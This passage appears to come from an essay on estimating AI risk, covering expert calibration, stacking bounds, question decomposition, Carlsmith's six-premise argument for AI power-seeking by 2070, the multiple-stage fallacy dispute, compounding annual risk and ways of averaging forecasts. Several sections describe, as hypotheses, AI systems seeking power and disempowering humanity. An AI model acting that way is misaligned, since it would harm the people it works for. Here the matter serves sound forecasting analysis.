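Researchers disagree about whether to ask people for the extremes or the central values first. Winkler and colleagues advise starting with the extremes, so that people don't fix on a central value and adjust too little from it. But they also cite a 1975 study by Selvidge in which people were better calibrated when they started with the central values.

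A pessimistic case is only useful if people take it into account. In 2000 Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues asked people to describe a pessimistic scenario for finishing a task, alone or alongside an optimistic one, and then predict when they would finish. The pessimistic scenarios did not affect the predictions, even when the researchers made them more plausible. People did use pessimistic scenarios when predicting how long someone else would take. In the worked funding estimate, project leaders who estimate the share of the risk that the project removes are likewise making a prediction about their own work. If they write both an optimistic and a pessimistic case, it would be safer for someone outside the project to choose the number.

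### How far off expert estimates are

Knowing that ranges are too narrow doesn't say how wide they should be. For that, researchers can compare experts' best estimates with what turned out to be true. Mosleh and Feldman (2016), in *A Meta-Data Informed Comparison of Expert Judgment Reliability*, did so for 6,635 predictions, dividing each true value by the estimate:

| | Physical quantities | Probabilities and frequencies |
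|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of true values | 0.34 to 3.5 times the estimate | 0.08 to 7 times |
| Middle 90% of true values | 0.17 to 9.8 times the estimate | 0.02 to 36 times |
| Estimates wrong by a factor of 10 or more | 8% | about 20% |

Back-of-envelope estimates usually aim to be right within a factor of ten. An expert estimating something like the size of volcanic debris can reasonably claim 90% confidence of meeting that aim. For a probability, the figure is closer to 80%, but the evidence is thin, consisting of 529 predictions about 67 items in nine subject areas.

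The errors grow as events get rarer. When the true probability was about 1 in 100,000, Mosleh and Feldman estimate that an expert had nearly a 60% chance of being wrong by a factor of ten, and was more likely to be too high than too low. Feldman (2016), in *A Meta-Data Informed Expert Judgment Aggregation and Calibration Technique*, gives the example of a plane running off the end of the runway on takeoff, which had an actual probability of about 1 in 15 million. Four estimates were 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 400,000, so the worst was about 150,000 times too high and the best about 40 times too high. In a set of questions about spaceflight, by contrast, some estimates were less than a ten-thousandth of the true figure, though Feldman suspects that the experts had read the questions differently.

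For the 5% risk in the worked funding estimate, the database's 80% range is 0.4% to 35%. The low end is above the break-even point of 0.25%, so uncertainty about the risk alone usually wouldn't change the decision. The 90% range starts at 0.1%, which is low enough to change it. These ranges are based on expert estimates of failures and accidents that somebody eventually counted, and most of the experts had relevant experience. Estimates of AI extinction risk are unlikely to be more accurate than theirs.

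### Stacking one bound on another

An estimate with several uncertain inputs should have a range, and the common shortcut is to multiply all the low ends together for the lower bound and all the high ends for the upper bound. Suppose that in the worked funding estimate, the risk and the share of it removed are each uncertain by a factor of 10 either way, and that both ranges are true 90% intervals. The central estimate is 40,000 expected lives saved, so the shortcut gives a range of 400 to 4 million, a factor of 100 either way.

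If the two errors are independent, this range is too wide. There is a 5% chance that the risk is below its low end and a 5% chance that the share is below its own, but they will seldom both be that low. The usual way to combine them is to treat the errors as bell curves on a logarithmic scale, where each input's 90% interval extends one order of magnitude either way. Independent errors add like the sides of a right triangle:

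*√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 orders of magnitude, and 10^1.41 ≈ 26*

If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the result is a factor of about 26 either way, or roughly 1,500 to 1 million lives. The range of 400 to 4 million is a 98% interval. The gap between the two methods widens with more inputs. For four inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 10 either way, multiplying the extremes together gives a factor of 10,000 either way, when the correct figure for independent errors is 100.

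The errors may not be independent. With a correlation *r* between them, the 1.41 becomes √(2 + 2*r*):

| Correlation between the two errors | Factor either way | 90% interval for lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10 | 4,000 to 400,000 |
| 0 | 26 | 1,500 to 1 million |
| 0.5 | 54 | 740 to 2.2 million |
| 1 | 100 | 400 to 4 million |

Stacking is right only in the last row, where the errors are fully correlated. The errors could be positively correlated, since someone who works on AI safety may overestimate both the danger and what a project can do about it. But if AI turns out to be very dangerous because it is very hard to control, a $10 million project will probably remove a smaller share of the risk, which would make the correlation negative. In most published estimates, the assumed correlation isn't stated.

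Stacking can also give a good answer by accident. Suppose two inputs have independent errors, and each was given a range of a factor of 10 either way when it should have been a factor of 26. The correct range for the result is then a factor of 100 either way, which is also what stacking the original bounds gives. Mosleh and Feldman's 90% range for probabilities is wider than a factor of 26, so a person who stacks two overconfident ranges may end up closer to the truth than one who combines them properly. Widening the inputs first is still better, because the two mistakes cancel only for certain numbers of inputs and amounts of overconfidence.

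No method of combining inputs accounts for a mistake in the structure of the calculation. In a European exercise that Winkler and colleagues describe, eight teams estimated how likely the same nuclear safety system was to fail, and the highest estimate was 25 times the lowest. After the teams compared their work, the ratio rose to 36. It fell to 9 when they all used the same fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, and the estimates almost matched when they also used the same data. A team that had varied only the inputs to its own fault tree would have missed much of this uncertainty.

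### Ranges for AI timelines

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability are among the few numbers in AI strategy that people regularly publish with percentiles. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), published by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland forecast when coding would be fully automated at a leading AI company. He put the 10th percentile in mid-2027, the median in mid-2032 and the 90th percentile in 2085. The ranges were wider for superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best humans at almost every mental task. In January 2026, Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165 and co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's from 2027 to 2195.

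These ranges are lopsided. Lifland's early bound for automated coding is five years before the median, and the late one is more than 50 years after it. The AI Futures Project explains that growth in computing power and in the research workforce slows in later years, so the same amount of probability is spread over more years. A small change in belief can therefore move the late bound by decades. Lifland's version of the model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. Adjusting for possible mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data moved the median by about a year and a half and the 90th percentile by 23 years, to 2085. That figure mostly represents a one-in-ten chance that automated coding takes a very long time, rather than a precise date.

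A lopsided range also makes it easy to compare the wrong numbers. AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that newspapers compared its old most likely year with its new median and reported a long delay. When a distribution has a long late tail, the most likely year comes well before the median, so this comparison can show a delay even if nobody has changed their mind. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything did move later, from 2028 to the end of 2030. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April both forecasters' medians for that milestone had moved about a year and a half earlier.

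Ranges of more than a century are too wide to plan a budget around, but Lifland's own forecasting history suggests that narrower ones would be risky. In 2021 Lifland put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at a little over 10%, with a median of 2060. By April 2025 Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts was 2031. The two milestones differ somewhat, but the new median was earlier than the old 10th percentile. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives something a 10% chance should expect at most a one-in-five chance of ever raising that to 50% or more. One such change could be bad luck, and Lifland's reasons for it included faster progress than expected, but it is also what we would expect to see if the original range was too narrow at the early end.

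A wide range can also hide a poor central estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a forecast of the length of software task that AI would be able to complete about half the time by the end of 2026. Task length was measured by how long a human expert would take. The median was 24 hours, the 20th percentile was about 15, and the 80th percentile was too long to measure accurately, so no result could have been clearly above the range. The forecaster decided after only a month that the predictions had been too low.

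In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project began forecasting when each milestone would arrive if progress were as fast as technically possible. The project had not said clearly whether its earlier forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of its forecasters had assumed no slowdown. Someone arguing for a law to slow AI can use the new dates to show how little time there might be without it. The dates are less suitable as a forecast of what will happen, because the ranges leave out wars, laws and voluntary pauses, any of which could make the real date later.

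The same update shows how much judgment goes into the width. The model gave a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of the authors, thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident, because extrapolating from three different measures of progress gave similar dates. But Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs for all three, and the authors admit they may have unconsciously chosen values that fitted their existing views. Halstead's adjustment seems safer, because people's intervals are often too narrow.

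### When "even on conservative assumptions" is fair

People often defend a rough estimate by saying that its conclusion holds even on conservative assumptions. For the worked funding estimate, someone might cut the risk from 5% to 0.5% and find that the project still costs only $2,500 per expected life, half the $5,000 benchmark. But this leaves the share of the risk removed at 0.01%. If that share is also ten times too high, the cost is $25,000 per expected life.

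Being cautious about every input can make the bound too pessimistic. Setting every input to a tenth of its estimate gives a result so low that, if the errors are independent, the true value has only about a 1% chance of being that low or lower. Few projects of any kind would pass that test. It is fairer to choose a low percentile of the result and state which one it is. With independent errors and a factor of 10 on each input, the 10th percentile is about 3,200 lives, at a cost of roughly $3,200 each, so the AI project still wins. At the 5th percentile, the cost is about $6,500 each, and it loses.

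The most direct way to test the claim is to calculate the chance that the project is worse than the benchmark, meaning that it saves fewer than 2,000 expected lives. On the same assumptions, that chance is about 6.5%, rising to 14% if the two errors are fully correlated. If each input is instead uncertain by a factor of 40, roughly what Mosleh and Feldman found for probabilities, the chance is about 17% even with independent errors. A donor might reasonably accept that risk, but shouldn't be told that the project wins "even on conservative assumptions". These percentages are also correct only if the central estimate is unbiased, which is doubtful for a project chosen because its estimate looked good.

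## Multiplying stages and adding up years

The 5% risk of extinction in the worked funding estimate is a single guess. Many people who estimate AI risk instead multiply the probabilities of several stages, such as someone building very capable AI and that AI turning out to have harmful goals. This is an example of decomposition, the forecasters' term for splitting a question into parts, estimating each one and combining the results. In experiments, decomposition has improved some estimates enormously and made others much worse. Nearly all of those experiments asked about quantities, such as the weight of a tobacco crop, rather than the probability of an event that can happen only once.

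### When splitting a question helps

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested 151 students at the Wharton School. Half answered questions directly, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. The other half estimated parts of the answer, including how many people smoked, how many cigarettes they smoked a day and how many cigarettes a pound of tobacco makes. Of the direct answers on tobacco, 64% were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the answers built from parts. Across all the questions and groups, estimating the parts gave a worse result in only one of 13 comparisons. It helped most where the students knew least, and made almost no difference when they estimated the number of American families, which was familiar to them.

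Almost 20 years later, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, got a less favorable result with 280 people and ten questions. The table gives the typical error as a factor, so 10 means ten times too high or too low.

| Question | Error of direct guess | Error from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
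| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20 | 16 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Estimating the parts separately improved five of the first six answers, which are in the millions or billions, but worsened three of the last four, which are small numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large numbers as roughly 20-fold, but they get that figure by subtracting one error from the other. On athletic shoes, for example, the error fell from 20 to 16, which they count as an improvement of 4. Dividing the errors instead gives a typical improvement of three or four times.

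People have very little sense of when an answer is wrong if the numbers are large. One of the 1975 questions was how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia high school students had sent in for a radio contest. The answer was 66.5 million, but the paper originally printed 66.5 billion, and other researchers cited the wrong number without noticing. Splitting the question lets people work with amounts they can picture, such as the number of cards one student might write.

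Splitting a question only works if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. People's guesses about each part of the wheat question varied less than their direct guesses, and estimating the parts cut the error from 46 to 7. On Argentine immigrants, the guesses about each part varied as much as the guesses about the total, so the split gave people several hard questions instead of one. If the errors are independent, multiplying four equally uncertain parts gives twice the error of a single part, measured in orders of magnitude. Splitting a question into four therefore helps only if people can estimate each part at least twice as well as the whole.

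The errors also shouldn't all be in the same direction. Two parts that are each 20% too high give a result 44% too high, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If the errors in four parts are fully correlated, people would have to estimate each part four times as well as the whole, not twice as well.

In both experiments the researchers split the questions into parts, but people who estimate AI risk nearly always have to do this themselves. Armstrong and colleagues also asked 11 students to split two questions on their own. These students did worse on both questions than 11 students who were given a ready-made split, though the difference was not statistically significant.

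### From quantities to one-off events

The blog post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* reports finding almost no tests of the method on yes-or-no forecasts. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that researchers had seldom compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group. The successes in the review came mostly from forecasting series of numbers, for example by estimating a trend and a seasonal pattern separately. The reviewers wrote that many other proposals rested on "an act of faith". The post suggests that four forecasters could run a first test in under six hours by spending 20 minutes on each of 70 questions and randomly choosing which ones to decompose.

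Such a test would need to hold effort constant. A commenter on *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, another version of the same post, points out that people who have to split a question probably think about it for longer, which might itself improve their forecasts. Theory only partly makes up for the missing test. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a formula for how random error in the parts carries over into the combined probability, but the main worry here is that people's answers lean in one direction.

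Adding a stage to a chain of probabilities can lower the product or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, because a probability is never more than 1. In estimates of other quantities, an extra factor can be larger or smaller than 1, so it can move the answer either way.

The arithmetic itself is a theorem called the chain rule. For three events it is:

*P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)*

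The "given" parts are essential. Suppose a jar holds jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, and each color is equally likely. The chance that the first bean is blue is 1 in 3. If it is, the rest must be too, so the chance of drawing five blue beans is also 1 in 3. Someone who forgets to update after the first bean uses 1/3 for each of the five draws, multiplies them and gets 1 in 243.

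### Six premises for a catastrophe by 2070

The best-known use of the chain rule in AI strategy is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates the probability that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070. The argument concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. Each credence in the table is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

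| By 2070: | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
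| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives the incentives premise 80% because planning seems useful for many tasks, and leaves 20% for a world in which collections of narrow, specialized systems do the work. He is least sure about the difficulty of building safe systems. Controlling an AI's goals looks hard, but developers might catch most problems in testing, and fear of lawsuits or a public backlash might stop them from releasing a system they didn't trust. He gives serious damage 65% because early accidents might lead people to act in time. The next line gets 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of the loss of all human power.

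In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. Faster progress in AI can't explain the whole increase, because even complete certainty that people will be able to build such systems would raise the product only from 5.1% to 7.9%. His view of the later premises, or of routes to catastrophe outside the list, must have changed too.

Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5% was uncertain. When he put low and high values into every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He says this is weak confirmation, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

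Other people's answers varied far more. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects outside reviews that Open Philanthropy paid for. Twelve reviewers gave overall figures from 0.00002% (1 in 5 million) to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Reviewers can disagree this much without anyone holding an extreme view on a single premise. Reviewer Ben Garfinkel's six answers multiply to 0.4%, and Daniel Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%. Their answers differ by at most a factor of five on any one premise, but Kokotajlo's are higher on all six, so the gaps multiply to a factor of more than 100.

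The pattern seems to be general. By one calculation, the reviewers' answers are positively correlated for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, so reviewers who worry more about one premise tend to worry more about the others. The sample is tiny, but this is what we would expect if a general outlook, such as a view of how well governments cope with new dangers, affects every answer. If so, someone whose outlook is wrong will be wrong in the same direction at every stage, and decomposition works worst when errors are correlated in this way.

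Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked 21 superforecasters about the same premises. Their medians were higher than Carlsmith's on the first three, at 80%, 90% and 58%, and much lower on the rest, at 25%, 5% and 40%. The six medians multiply to 0.2%, but the superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1%. The two figures can differ because the middle answer to each question can come from a different person. Anyone using either figure should say which one it is. The choice matters in the worked funding estimate because the break-even risk, 0.25%, lies between them.

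### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people should not estimate probabilities by multiplying stages at all. He calls the problem the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets a number that is far too small.

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of getting through each. When Yudkowsky wrote about this in early 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Two more stages at 50% would mean a 25% chance, but prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, gave Trump 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

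One surprising result can't show that 2% was a bad forecast, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low figure might have been reasonable at the start. The gap between 25% and 74% is stronger evidence of a flaw. A candidate who has already won four rounds is probably stronger than expected, and so more likely to win the remaining ones, but a flat 50% for each stage doesn't account for this.

This is the jelly bean mistake, and knowing about it is not enough to avoid it. Yudkowsky suspects that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one. He also criticized an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. A commenter noticed that Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, a likely reason would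 be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make most of the later obstacles smaller. Kaufman used about 30 probabilities, and most people could not adjust each one for every earlier surprise.

A chain also gives too low a probability if some of its stages aren't required. Multiplying the probabilities of six premises gives the chance that all six are true, but the outcome might happen even if one of them is false. Carlsmith agrees that the 5% is a lower bound for this reason. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases.

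The remaining problem is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities, especially if they have read about overconfidence. A cautious-sounding 90% at every stage can add up to a very confident conclusion:

| Probability given to each stage | Total for 5 stages | Total for 10 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

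Suppose the right probability for some event is 90% and a skeptic divides it into 24 stages. A person would have to give each stage 99.6% on average for the product to be 90%. Most people would think it arrogant to give a figure that high, but if they give each stage 95% instead, the product falls to 29%. Yudkowsky adds that someone who wants a low answer will be tempted to keep adding stages.

Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities assumed success at the earlier stages, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was much more likely than any other. He also resented the suggestion that he wanted cryonics to fail. He asked to see more cases of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. Other commenters took his side. One had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, and remembered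 its top forecasters multiplying stages "all the time".

Kaufman has a point, because the chain rule is true and the fallacy can only be in the numbers that people put into it. A critic should have to say which number is wrong. Carlsmith also argues for splitting the question, because some events need many things to happen and a person who estimates the total directly may not notice how many. Silver's forecast is one famous miss, and nobody seems to have collected the cases in which multiplying stages gave a better answer than a direct guess. But people plausibly do condition too weakly when they estimate AI risk, because they have to imagine several unprecedented events in a row.

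Multiplying stages can also make survival look unlikely. Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report and is Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, argued that many things must go right for humanity to survive. With five steps at 50% each, the risk of catastrophe is 3% if all five are required for catastrophe, but 97% if all five are required for survival. Carlsmith did rewrite the argument in terms of humanity being fine, but he kept the same stages, so humanity is fine if any one of them fails. That version again gives a risk of about 5% and doesn't address Soares's objection.

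A simple check is to estimate the total directly before multiplying, then compare the two results. Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters whether their direct estimate would have been different. If the two estimates differ, the forecaster has to find out which stage caused the difference or why the direct estimate was wrong. People tend to choose a number between the two instead, which is easier. MacGregor and Armstrong cite a 1991 experiment in which people who had two estimates of the same quantity usually did this.

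### The dispute over a 2.6% estimate

The same argument came up again in 2026, over a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares about AI more capable than humans. The reviewer, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, thought the authors far too certain of disaster and listed five ways in which humanity might escape it:

- People never build such AI (10%).
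- Ordinary training makes it safe without special effort (70%).
- Researchers find better methods that make it safe (70%).
- AI systems cause an alarming near miss, and people shut them down (60%).
- The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

Each figure assumes that the escapes above it have failed. The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger also pointed out that even with a 90% chance of things going wrong at each of five stages, disaster is only 59% likely, and at 80% it is about 33% likely.

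Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that this was the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had answered that charge in advance, writing that errors are possible in both directions and that the estimates were explicitly conditional. The blogger also argued that Silver's stages were different, because a candidate who gets through the first three will very likely get through the rest, whereas a badly trained AI might still be stopped.

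Harms accepts that reasoning in stages can be useful, but argues that saying "given that the earlier steps failed" is different from working out what the world would then be like. His best example is the pair of 70% figures. The case for better methods relies partly on giving an AI good drives through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for behavior they want. But that stage assumes that ordinary training, which already uses reinforcement learning, has failed. The same evidence therefore raises two probabilities that are supposed to be separate.

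An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose making AI safe is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, ordinary training and better methods each have a 95% chance of working, and if it is hard, each has a 45% chance. Averaged over both cases, each has a 70% chance, the same figure Bentham's Bulldog gives. But if ordinary training has failed, the problem is probably hard, and the chance that better methods work drops to 49%. That change alone raises the risk from 2.6% to 4.4%.

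The two also disagreed about what the stages meant, and no one can judge whether two stages overlap without knowing exactly what each one covers. Harms read the ordinary-training stage as covering one technique, learning from human ratings, even after discussing the stages with Bentham's Bulldog. Another reader then suggested that Bentham's Bulldog had meant ordinary safety methods in general, and Harms conceded that, if so, much of his criticism of that stage might fail.

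Harms has good reason to say that the 2.6% estimate leaves out some routes to a bad outcome. It covers only AI that acts against its makers' wishes. It excludes people using AI to kill or dominate others, a risk that Bentham's Bulldog separately put at about 8%. Harms adds that one rogue system could do the damage while most others are safe, and that people could gradually lose control without any single disaster.

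Neither of them finds the lower number reassuring. Bentham's Bulldog calls a 2.6% risk insane and wants far more work on AI safety. They disagree about whether the world needs to stop building more capable AI until that work is done, and correcting the estimate from 2.6% to 4.4% would not settle that disagreement.

### Listing routes instead of stages

Adding the missing routes to an estimate introduces an error in the opposite direction. In an experiment published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, with a last branch for "all other problems". They asked how often each was the cause. Some people got a shorter diagram with several of the main causes removed. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen about sixfold,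 but it only about doubled. Experienced mechanics also underestimated the missing causes.

People give too little probability to causes that a question doesn't name, so their total estimate rises when the question lists them. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler called this unpacking and built a theory of probability judgment around it in 1994. In one of their experiments, Stanford students estimated the chance that a random death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when the question listed accidents and homicide. The separate answers for natural and unnatural causes added up to 126%, but the correct total is 100%.

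Unpacking can make an estimate better or worse. Natural causes account for more than 90% of American deaths, so listing them moved the students' estimates closer to the truth, while listing unnatural causes moved their estimates further away. Likewise, a person who reads a vivid list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe may be correcting for dangers they had overlooked or just responding to the list's length.

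Simple addition also counts some futures more than once. If three routes to catastrophe each have a 20% chance, adding them gives 60%. But more than one could happen, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If all three depend on the same underlying condition, such as governments failing to regulate AI, the chance of at least one could be as low as 20%.

Forecasters can guard against unpacking by listing the routes to a good outcome in as much detail as the routes to a bad one, and making all the probabilities add up to 100%. Tversky and Koehler's students could not have given 73% and 53% if they had judged natural and unnatural causes together this way. For AI, the routes to a good outcome would include successful safety research, effective laws, and systems that never become capable enough to be dangerous, but few people who publish a p(doom) have listed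 them.

### Risk over many years

A forecast covering many years is also a chain, with one stage for each year that humanity has to survive. If the risk is *f* every year, the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *T* times, and the chance of a catastrophe at some point is:

*1 − (1 − f)^T*

If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the risk over the century is about 63%. Adding up the years would give 100%, and at 2% a year it would give an impossible 200%. Addition is accurate enough when the total is small.

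| Risk per year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |

Harms uses the 63% as a warning. A person asked about the chance of surviving AI in 2093, given survival until then, might say that they know little about 2093 but that 99% seems reasonable. The same answer for every year implies that a catastrophe within the century is more likely than not, which the person may not believe. An answer of 99.9% would sound much the same but imply a 9.5% chance of catastrophe over the century. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between those two annual figures, so it is usually better to ask about the whole period and convert the answer to an annual figure.

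A total risk *P* spread evenly over *T* years is a yearly risk of 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*). Converting to yearly risk can show that two forecasts are closer than they look. Toby Ord's 10% for AI over a century is twice Carlsmith's original 5% by 2070, but Carlsmith's forecast covered only 49 years. Spread evenly, both come to about 0.1% a year.

The risk is unlikely to be the same every year. It might be high while AI is becoming more capable than people and much lower afterwards, if the world gets through that period safely. A forecaster can allow for this by multiplying the survival chances for each period. A risk of 2% a year for 20 years, followed by 0.1% a year for 80, gives a 38% risk over the century, more than half of it in the first 20 years.

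Years are also related to one another, as stages are. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% every year or zero every year. The average is 1% a year, which seems to imply 63% over a century. But the risk over the century is either 87% or zero, with equal probability, so the right answer is 43%. Each safe year is evidence that the risk was low all along, just as each of Trump's wins was evidence that he was a strong candidate. Ignoring these connections makes the risk look too low when the stages lead to catastrophe, and too high when they are years of survival.

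Compounding also changes what a safety project is worth. If the risk is a steady 1% a year, a project that removed all the risk for a single year would lower the century's total risk only from 63.4% to 63.0%, because the other 99 years would still each carry a 1% risk.

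## Averaging estimates that differ by orders of magnitude

Someone who has collected several estimates of the same risk usually wants to combine them into one number. Suppose a donor asks two experts for the chance that AI kills everyone, trusts them equally, and gets 0.1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%. The geometric mean is 1%, which is ten times the lower estimate and a tenth of the higher one. Both calculations are correct, but the first answer is five times the second. Published estimates of AI risk differ by much more than a factor of 100, so the choice of average can change the answer more than a good deal of new evidence would.

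### Three averages

The median is the middle estimate when they are in order, or halfway between the middle two if their number is even. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average:

*(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n*

The geometric mean of odds takes three steps. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so each probability *p* becomes *o = p ÷ (1 − p)*. The odds are then multiplied together, and the *n*th root of the product is the pooled odds:

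*O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)*

Finally, the formula *O ÷ (1 + O)* converts the pooled odds, *O*, back into a probability. The method is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds, and many forecasters call it averaging log odds.

The two experts' estimates, 0.1% and 10%, correspond to odds of 1 to 999 and 1 to 9. The geometric mean of these odds is the square root of 1/8,991, or about 1 to 95, which is a probability of 1.04%. In the worked funding estimate, this probability gives a cost of about $1,200 per expected life saved, compared with $248 for the arithmetic mean of 5.05%.

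The two means also respond very differently when an expert has second thoughts:

| The two estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 0.1% and 20% | 10.05% | 1.56% |
| 0.01% and 10% | 5.01% | 0.33% |
| 0.0001% and 10% | 5.00% | 0.03% |

If the less worried expert finds evidence that lowers their risk estimate a thousandfold, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls enough to make the AI project less cost-effective than malaria nets.

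### From 18.7% to 1.6%

Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) that people had overestimated AI risk by averaging badly. Bates entered the essay in a contest held by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if someone builds AI with broadly human abilities, and treated a figure below 3% as grounds for a major change of direction. The essay later won a $25,000 third prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

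Bates surveyed 42 readers of three online communities with a strong interest in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. The questions were adapted from Carlsmith's premises, but they took for granted that the AI Carlsmith described would be invented and left out deliberate misuse. Respondents answered each question assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Average, all 42 | Average, 14 experts |
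|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use such AI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI gets an opportunity to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
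| All six multiplied | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The multiplied and direct answers roughly agree. Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, a computer picked a respondent at random for each of the six questions and multiplied the six answers. About half the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, which became the headline figure.

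The low results are so common because one low answer makes the whole product low, and even an answer of 100% can't raise it. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% multiply to only 1.3%. Bates concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that a minority of very dangerous worlds keeps the ordinary average high.

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilizations when the galaxy seems to have room for many. The usual calculation multiplies a best guess for each of several factors, such as how often life begins, and gets a large number. Sandberg and colleagues instead drew each factor at random from the published estimates, and found that the average number of civilizations can be large even when there is a good chance that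 there are none. The blogger Scott Alexander explained this with a coin toss. If God made 10 billion civilizations on heads and none on tails, the average would be 5 billion, but seeing none would be unsurprising because the coin lands tails half the time.

### Opinions and possible worlds

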